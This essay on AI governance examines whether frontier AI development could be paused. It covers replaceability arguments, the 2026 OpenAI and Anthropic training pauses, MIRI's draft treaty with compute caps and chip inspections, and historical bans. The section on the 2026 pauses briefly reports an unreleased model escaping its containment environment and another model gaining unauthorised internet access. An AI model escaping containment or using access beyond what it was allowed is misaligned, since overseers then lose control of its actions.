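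This works well against a developer who says that it speeds up the field only slightly. It works less well against one whose refusal would change nothing because a rival would finish on the same day. An argument from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) applies to that second case. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone makes nobody worse off. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each has acted wrongly even though the man would have died anyway.

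In practice, though, a rival rarely finishes on exactly the same day, and even a small difference matters when the stakes are this high. If one company's refusal lowered the probability of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8.3 million lives in expectation. Anthropic's presence at the frontier would save as many if it lowered the probability by the same amount. The moral arguments therefore leave open whether a careful company should build, but they show that "someone else would do it" is not enough to justify building, and that the company needs evidence that its presence makes things better.

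### What a joint refusal would change

A joint refusal by developers could have a large effect even if each is right that its own refusal would change little. Suppose five companies would each finish a dangerous model in 24 months, and the next developer would need 36. The model arrives when the first developer finishes, so it would still arrive in 24 months if one of the five dropped out, but a year later if all five did.

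If a group of developers halts, the length of the delay depends on the best developer outside the group. The delay is the time by which that developer lags behind the group, plus any extra time it needs without a leader to learn from through published research and distillation.

Estimates of the lag vary. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put open models about four months behind the frontier, and in July the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. In November Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These figures aren't fully consistent, because a Chinese company that publishes an open model four months behind the frontier can't be six months behind on the same measure. But benchmarks may make followers look closer to the frontier than they are,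 and public comparisons leave out models that companies have trained but not released.

As a rough calculation, suppose the leader would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and the best outsider normally advances at the same speed. The outsider can still copy existing models until it catches up with them. It then has to make 24 months' worth of progress without a leader. If this reduces its speed by a quarter, the remaining work takes 24 ÷ 0.75 = 32 months, which adds 8 months to the lag.

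| Who halts | Best remaining developer | Its lag | Delay if its speed doesn't change | Delay if it loses a quarter of its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US company in the lead | Another US company | About 3 months | 3 months | 3 months, since it still has other leaders to learn from |
| All US companies | A Chinese company | 6–12 months | 6–12 months | 14–20 months |
| The US and China | Unknown | Perhaps 36 months | 36 months | 44 months |

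The loss of a quarter and the 36-month lag of whoever comes third are only illustrative. With Epoch's four months instead of Amodei's range, a halt by all US companies would gain four months, or 12 if the outsider slowed down. The true figures could also be lower, because engineers, customers and investors might move to the developer that keeps going.

The replaceability argument is fairly strong for a single company but much weaker for the whole US industry. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, the world would gain a few months at best, and nothing if Anthropic weren't in the lead. By Amodei's own figures, a joint American halt would gain six months to a year even without slowing Chinese developers, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

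Amodei's stronger objection is that such a halt would use up the American lead. China would have caught up by the end, and a government he considers dangerous might have the most advanced models. The United States could pause for less time than its lead and resume while still ahead, which is close to what he means by pacing. He would also protect the lead with export controls on chips. His objection therefore applies to a long halt by the United States alone, but not to one that includes China. thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly if China had to advance the frontier itself. Replacing a leader takes different skills from catching up with one, and all of these estimates come from a period when Chinese developers had someone to follow.

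### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, which gives some idea of what one company's restraint achieves. In August, after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI says it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. The same month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

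OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman then told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, and adds that getting them to agree may be difficult. Later that month OpenAI paused again on its own, this time after an internal model got unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models and said that this hurt its competitive position. It also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls the decision one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour.

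On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety and security weren't good enough by then. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that didn't meet its standards.

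After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its rivals continued to introduce new models, so customers could soon buy one from another company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. Anthropic itself announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, about six weeks after OpenAI shelved its model.

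Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay, which is true relative to the competition. If Anthropic leads by three months, it has given up about half of its lead. But six weeks out of a year slows a company by only about 12 percent. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company would therefore have to slow down by half just to return to its earlier pace.

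It is also hard to tell how much these pauses hurt the companies. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, although other news may have moved them. In September OpenAI had so many customers for Astra that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that is short of chips loses less by pausing a training run, since it can use some of the freed chips to serve customers. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks and survive, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

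### Whether careful builders improve the rest

Amodei calls a careful company's influence on its rivals a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can use, and its practices attract good researchers. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

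Some practices have spread to other developers. In June 2025 Amodei wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted policies similar to Anthropic's for disclosing how they test models and reduce risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that after Amodei's September essay, Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. It also reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could at most keep new capabilities from the public.

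*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, is another example. Published in November 2026, it discloses internal figures on how well OpenAI's models predict text, even though these help competitors see where the company stands. Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them, and linked to Amodei's September essay. The figures are for log-perplexity, which measures the prediction error that pretraining reduces, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that it couldn't predict beforehand. Pachocki expects more between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

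He proposes that developers agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they can monitor AI well enough, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. This is so far only a proposal for a conditional halt, made by someone who builds the models.

But Anthropic's influence doesn't explain everything its rivals did. OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's first essay and followed a failure at OpenAI itself, so it might well have happened without Anthropic. A practice can also become much weaker as it spreads. thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks the race to the top works badly if even the best company's standards are far too low, since Anthropic then encourages others to race towards superintelligence and gets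 inadequate precautions in return.

The clearest evidence against the race to the top is that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, until February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

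One can defend the change by citing *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), which described such commitments as first versions that companies should try out and revise as they learn more. Karnofsky was right that nobody could write perfect rules so early. But a company can revise a commitment because it has found a better way to reduce the risk or because keeping the commitment has become expensive, and making the pause depend on a competitor's position looks more like the second reason. Amodei himself had warned in June 2025 that companies might lose their incentive to be open about risks as models became more powerful, and that laws might have to replace that incentive.

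Disclosure and testing seem to spread most easily between competitors. They cost a company some money and require it to give up some secrecy. A company that promises to stop could lose its place in the market, and on this point competition led Anthropic to act more like its rivals. If every company adopts the new rule and the leading ones are only a few months apart, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their models are, because none has a significant lead.

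A law could remove that problem by binding all developers, at least within one country. Amodei's fifth principle would do this by letting the authorities block a model whose safeguards fall short of its capabilities. This is similar to the pledge that Anthropic gave up, but Anthropic could not drop a legal requirement when a rival got too close. It is uncertain whether the company will fight for such a law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed by the end of November would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

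## Whether a halt could be enforced now that the methods are public

Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to train a large language model. Amodei calls stopping infeasible, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent in AI of enriched uranium. But training a frontier model also requires resources, some of which are still hard to get.

### What is still scarce

The scarcest input is the specialised chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies were involved in making these chips in 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants could run the process used for most AI chips. Such plants need machines that print circuits with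 extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. Two or three companies dominated production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would therefore have few factories to watch, though China is building its own supply chain.

A developer also needs a building with an enormous supply of electricity. One H100, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit of measurement, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the site's transmission lines and heat.

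Skilled people are also scarce, despite the published papers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. The head of an Amazon research lab said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget, though tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

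Chips are in one way easier to control than uranium, because companies typically replace AI chips after a few years, while enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely. A country cut off from the chip factories would gradually fall behind. In the 2020s a frontier developer still depends on a handful of suppliers, though Narayanan and Kapoor may be right in the long run, as better methods reduce the number of chips needed.

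The United States already uses export controls to restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries. Smugglers get around these controls, and Scher and colleagues think they have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Enforcing a halt would be harder than denying chips to one rival, because governments would have to know how chips were being used everywhere, including in the United States.

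### The agreement that MIRI drafted

Scher and his co-authors belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which published its draft agreement in November 2025 and a conference version in July 2026. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledge that governments don't yet want to.

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China and open to every other country. The two would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would run the inspections. Members could own AI chips and use them under supervision, but non-members normally couldn't buy any, which would give countries a reason to join. Taiwan makes most of the chips but has a disputed status, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules and the inspectors without signing.

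The main limits concern the size of a training run, counted in single steps of arithmetic, and the number of chips in one place:

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
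| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | No monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 together | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Very few private individuals would come near the limit of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A leading system costs hundreds of millions to develop. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after its training, which may be too late. It calls its cap a gamble because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need.

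Countries would have 120 days to declare their clusters and gather them into facilities that inspectors can reach. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

The coalition would also ban or supervise research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but think a cap on computation would fail without it.

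If a country broke the rules or built dangerous AI outside the coalition, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. A member could leave after a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

The voting rules create a problem that these penalties don't solve. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the two countries' own intelligence services, and the draft lets either country act alone on credible evidence. Between the two countries that matter most, the agreement would rest on mutual surveillance and threats. That may be realistic, but it works only while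 both governments prefer a halt to a race (discussed in a later section).

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty. Training above a compute threshold would trigger strict oversight and audits, which an international network of AI safety institutes would supervise. A developer that met the requirements could go ahead. Governments would still need to know who was training what, and much of the work on tracking chips would therefore serve either treaty.

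### What happens to existing models

The draft leaves existing models in service, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so Scher and colleagues try to stop anyone from greatly improving those models. They would limit further training to 10²³ operations, about 2 percent of the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ used to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Under that limit, a hospital could adapt the model to its own records, but a developer could not legally put it through another long training run.

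The draft would therefore impose a halt without withdrawing models that are already public. The millions of downloads of gpt-oss-120b make the limit on further training harder to enforce, but they don't make it easier to hide the much larger training run that a new frontier model needs.

### How long a cap would last

Better methods would gradually weaken the cap. Suppose that methods improve *r*-fold each year. After *t* years, a run at the cap can do what a run of 10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ operations could do at the start. The largest training runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times the cap. A run within the cap would match them when *r*ᵗ = 500, which gives

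*t* = ln 500 / ln *r*.

The answer depends heavily on *r*, and estimates of it vary widely. The standard estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pretraining computation needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computation. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

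Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for the rate across all training, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. It also describes a study that found a rate of 2.23 for changes to algorithms alone, excluding better data and post-training.

| Improvement a year | Source | Years until a run at the cap matches the late-2025 frontier |
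|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | Study described by Epoch AI, algorithms only | 7.7 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess, all training | 2.7 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 |

The highest rate is the least trustworthy. MIRI's method gave yearly rates from about 2 to about 30,000 for individual capability levels. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic attributed the high rate to two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of computation. Leaving them out lowered the weighted average to 44, but the median stayed at 16. The critic also suspected that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. The post's author ended up expecting a rate of about 20 for the following year,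 with a range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's guess of 10 is a reasonable middle figure, though it deserves little weight.

At that rate the cap would lose its margin in under three years, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. MIRI doesn't consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in the relevant sense, so losing the margin wouldn't immediately mean disaster. But anyone with about a million dollars and access to enough chips could by then legally train such a model, and the next improvements would produce models whose dangers are unknown.

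Waiting makes this worse. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one or two years after it was written. If methods improve tenfold a year, a two-year delay uses up a factor of 100 out of the 500 before the halt begins.

The technical body could respond by lowering the cap. At a tenfold annual rate, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² within two years, and at a threefold rate within about four. But 16 unmonitored H100s can complete a run of 10²² operations in a week. To enforce a lower cap, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

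### Whether a halt would slow the methods down

The cap would keep its margin for 20 years only if methods improved by at most 36 percent a year, which is far below every estimate in the table. But those estimates all come from years when thousands of well-paid people were trying to improve the methods, with ever more chips to experiment on.

A ban would take away most of the funding and publications. Most researchers want a legal job, and Scher and colleagues reasonably expect many would move to other work. They are less confident that a ban would stop a small group using an unusual approach and ordinary computers, since intelligence agencies could easily miss it.

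Much of the measured progress also comes from better data, including text distilled from stronger models. Distillation could continue under a halt, but only until small developers had caught up with the existing frontier. The catch-up rates in the table may therefore be a fair guide to how soon a training run at the cap could match the 2025 frontier, but they probably overstate how fast anyone could go beyond it.

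Some improvements help only in large training runs. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued up to 10²³ operations, the total gain from the transformer and later changes would exceed 20,000-fold, and most of it would come from two innovations. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large scale, while some smaller changes saved no training computation. Progress of this kind slows when training runs stop growing. A ban on large experiments would also make it harder to discover which new ideas work at scale.

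The evidence for this is still thin. The experiment stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extends its trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models recently improved a good deal in a year when training computation hardly grew, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, freezing the size of training runs would not be enough, and the halt would depend heavily on the research ban.

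Even a ban that had been working could fail suddenly if a new discovery made its cap on computation too high. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress. Officials might not hear about another such discovery in time to lower the cap.

### Secret data centres

The obvious way to cheat is to hide some chips, and how much this matters depends on the size of the hidden cluster. The table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for how easily inspectors could find a cluster and how long the cluster would take to reach the cap. The last column multiplies that time by 500.

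| H100s in the cluster | How easy to find | When the authors expect to have registered it | Time to reach the cap | Time for a late-2025 frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | Day 1 | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | Difficult | Day 100 | 4 months | 160 years |
| 16 | Probably not reliable | Year 2 | 2 years | 1,000 years |

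Early in a halt, a secret project would need a large site to produce a frontier model in a useful time. Ten thousand H100s draw seven megawatts, not counting cooling. If a government disguised such a site as a factory, inspectors could look for it by visiting every aluminium smelter and desalination plant that uses similar amounts of power. They could also compare chipmakers' sales records with the declared clusters and interview the technicians who install cooling systems. The project would also need many people, any of whom might report it.

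Secret training becomes a much bigger problem as methods improve. If training became a hundred times more efficient, a cluster of 1,000 chips could match the late-2025 frontier in two months instead of 16 years. The cluster would draw less than a megawatt and be easy to hide in an industrial building. So the halt can probably survive some cheating in its early years, provided it also holds back algorithmic progress.

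The draft has gaps from the start. Countries would have 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 chips, but the appendix estimates two years for finding the smallest ones. Armies and intelligence agencies may refuse to let foreigners into their data centres, so Scher and colleagues would allow lighter inspections there, although those are the sites where a government would most want to hide something. The smuggled chips in China might also be enough for a frontier training run if someone gathered them in one place. Tracking new chips from the factory onwards would at least stop that hidden stock from growing, and the chips already in it would age.

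### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors who find a data centre must still work out what its chips are doing, because the same chips can serve a permitted chatbot or train a prohibited model. Under the draft, the operator declares how the chips are being used, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic help to reveal work that the operator left out.

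Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical by requiring slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so a chatbot could keep running over the slow cables. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Research on chips that can report on or restrict their own use is young. In a 2024 study for the Center for a New American Security, Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop versions that can resist a capable government which fears being caught. Weaker versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues, who use this study, had seen no significant progress more than a year later. They hope that engineers could eventually fit existing chips with such mechanisms in one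 or two years, as long as governments already knew where the chips were. Software updates alone would not be enough, because owners can decline to install them. Until better hardware exists, a halt would need inspectors with constant access to the chips.

### Getting more out of published models

People could still improve existing models without training a new frontier model. Sixteen H100s would take two years to train a new model up to the 10²⁴ cap, but only about 73 days to reach the 10²³ limit on further training of an existing one, so a small group could break the second limit in secret much more easily than the first. The further-training limit also applies to each run separately, so inspectors would need some way to stop people from exceeding it through a series of permitted runs.

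Users can also get better answers by letting a model work on a problem for longer or by finding better ways to instruct it. The draft doesn't prohibit methods that leave the weights unchanged. The technical body would test whether new techniques were making old models more dangerous and could tighten other limits in response. Large-scale use would need many chips, which would be monitored. Someone with 16 chips could run only a few copies of a large model at once, so they couldn't easily assemble thousands of automated researchers.

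This reply is weaker in late 2026 than when Scher and colleagues made it. Their draft would mainly prevent training, and in August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use alone to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They wrote that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well. By September 2026 Amodei was saying that AI had begun to speed up its own development. That isn't full automation, but an agreement signed after 2026 would probably need to include checks on what people use the most capable models for.

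Detecting whether customers are using a model for prohibited AI research is harder than telling training from ordinary use. Companies could look for it the way they already look for customers who seem to be designing biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how reliable that would be. It would not work for an open-weight model running on somebody's own machine. Each capable model whose weights are published before a halt therefore makes the halt harder to enforce, though it doesn't make a new frontier training run easier to hide.

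### Unused chips and a sudden jump

People often call the stock of unused chips that OpenAI warned about in 2023 an "overhang." Before the draft appeared, the computation used in frontier training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year. If the available chips grew fourfold a year through a five-year halt, the first run afterwards could be about 1,000 times larger than the last one before it, and developers would skip all the models in between.

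That figure is an upper limit, since companies that couldn't train larger models would buy fewer chips. The draft would also ban the design of better AI chips and let the Executive Council limit how many chips factories make each year. A halt could also end gradually. If the inspectors who enforced the cap raised it tenfold a year, training runs would take almost three years to return to 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would give researchers time to test each new generation of models.

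An overhang is more dangerous if the agreement collapses. A government with 100,000 H100s could repeat a late-2025 frontier run in two months, and if it had decided to cheat, it would not give a year's notice. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle the chips and the factories, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided against it because people would lose the use of existing models. They mention compromises such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

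Even if the halt collapsed, superintelligence would be unlikely to arrive sooner than it would have under uninterrupted development, because a halt gives companies less reason to build chips. A collapse could, however, make the final stage faster and leave less time to react, especially if several governments started racing at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about brittle restrictions applies here, since society would suddenly need defences it had neglected during the halt. The draft suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, but it sets no schedule for raising the cap.

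## Whether widely used technologies have been stopped before

Inspectors could probably enforce a halt for some years if governments agreed to one and kept to it. Useful technologies have been stopped after they had spread, though people who doubt that governments would commit to a halt sometimes claim otherwise. Not all of these successes support the case for a halt.

### Acting early and acting late

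David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too deeply embedded in the economy to control easily. He called this the dilemma of control. He preferred choices that would be easy to correct once people found a mistake, and didn't think better forecasts would solve the dilemma.

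Existing language models fit Collingridge's description well, since people learned about some of the harms only after hundreds of millions had started using the models. Models that nobody has built yet would be easy to give up, but their effects are unknown, so a government that halts them has to act on a forecast. Collingridge distrusted forecasts, but his preference for correctable choices gives some support to a halt, because governments could lift it later but could not reverse an extinction.

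Stopping a technology takes more than good timing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. *The Closing Window* (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. Someone can want governments to keep that ability without wanting a halt now.

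The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" to describe how large technical systems, such as electricity networks, develop. Society shapes a system while it is young. As the system grows, it gains factories, trained engineers, investors and laws written around it, and it begins to shape society in return. A mature system can still change course, but usually only when several of these supports come under pressure at once.

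On Collingridge's account, the next frontier model looks like a technology in its infancy, because it has no users yet. Hughes's account makes it a new part of an already large system, with data centres in place and staff and investors who expect the work to continue. Both are partly right, so a halt would be much easier on users than on the companies and their backers.

### Two products that governments ended

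Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam around the world by 1974. That year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, before anyone had conclusively shown that CFCs caused the hole. The treaty at first required countries to halve their production of CFCs. Later amendments ended production for nearly all uses, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

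DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986 and later sold substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes an international body for AI, cites the Protocol as a precedent and stresses the move to safer chemicals called HFCs. A ban can evidently work with an imperfect substitute, since HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to cut too.

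Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although official production had stopped. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Leaded petrol took far longer to disappear. American drivers began buying it in 1923, and the next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. The fuel's makers suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed in 1926, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research into its safety.

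The US government began to phase out leaded petrol in 1973. By then it had a second reason to do so. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean a car's exhaust, so new cars needed unleaded petrol. As *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* points out, unleaded petrol was at first less competitive than leaded petrol but later overtook it. In 2010 Innospec, one of the last makers of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing foreign officials to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

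Governments phased out CFCs and leaded petrol by stopping new supply and letting the existing stock run out, with little recall of what had already been sold. Under the Montreal Protocol, families could keep their old refrigerators until they broke. Drivers burned the last leaded petrol within weeks of buying it.

### Asbestos

Builders put asbestos into walls and roofs that last for generations, so it remains in place long after people stop installing it. A British government report documented lung disease among asbestos workers in 1930. Britain limited factory dust soon afterwards, but didn't ban the two most dangerous kinds of asbestos until 1985, or white asbestos until 1999. The United States banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of that ban in 1991. The government then banned white asbestos in 2024. Other countries, led by Russia, still mine over a million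 tonnes of asbestos a year.

Asbestos had substitutes too, but roofs and brakes needed different ones, and asbestos cement was cheap. Asbestos-related disease also appears decades after exposure. Governments had less reason to act together than with CFCs, because a country that bans asbestos protects its own people whatever its neighbours do. Even after a ban, the asbestos already in buildings remains, and removing it carelessly can be more dangerous than leaving it alone.

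### Two techniques restrained before wide use

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within a year, European governments began signing an agreement against human cloning, and many countries have since banned it. No one has produced a confirmed human clone, even though Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. But few people wanted a clone badly enough to take the risk. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and most couples who couldn't conceive had safer options. A Chinese researcher did break the rules in the related field of human gene editing, and the authorities jailed him after the gene-edited babies were born.

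The pause on recombinant DNA is a closer parallel, because the researchers gave up work they wanted to do. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a modified microbe could escape and cause cancer. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that many leading scientists stopped their own experiments, and that in 1974 a committee asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain kinds of experiment. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that research could resume with safeguards. US government guidelines followed in 1976.

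Paul Berg, one of the organisers, later wrote that academic and industrial laboratories had all observed the pause. But the Soviet Union was starting a secret biological weapons programme that would use the same methods. The pause was also short and covered only some experiments, in a field that had no products to sell yet.

Advocates of AI safety have deliberately borrowed from Asilomar. The Future of Life Institute held an invitation-only conference on AI that produced a set of principles, and later called for a pause. Blue and Hogan (2024) object that the institute also copied Asilomar's faults, chiefly its reliance on experts to write the rules for a technology that affects everyone. Asilomar was unusual in setting rules in advance. According to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), most US rules on biological safety came in response to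 crimes, laboratory accidents or outbreaks.

### Nuclear weapons and encryption

In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The International Atomic Energy Agency has monitored nuclear material since 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered access to civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Many of these countries also had a powerful ally that promised to defend them. But the treaty left the existing arsenals in place, and their owners continue to modernise them.

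The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body and eventually give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first, so it rejected the plan, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning. One lesson they draw is that a country won't consider a proposal fair if it locks in a rival's lead. China could raise the same objection to a halt that froze American companies a few months ahead of Chinese ones.

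Encryption, scrambling messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, was almost entirely government work until the 1970s. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop government funding of such research. An engineering society received a warning that its cryptography conference would break arms-export law. The NSA had more success in 1979, when it started talking to academics and the two sides agreed on a limited review of research.

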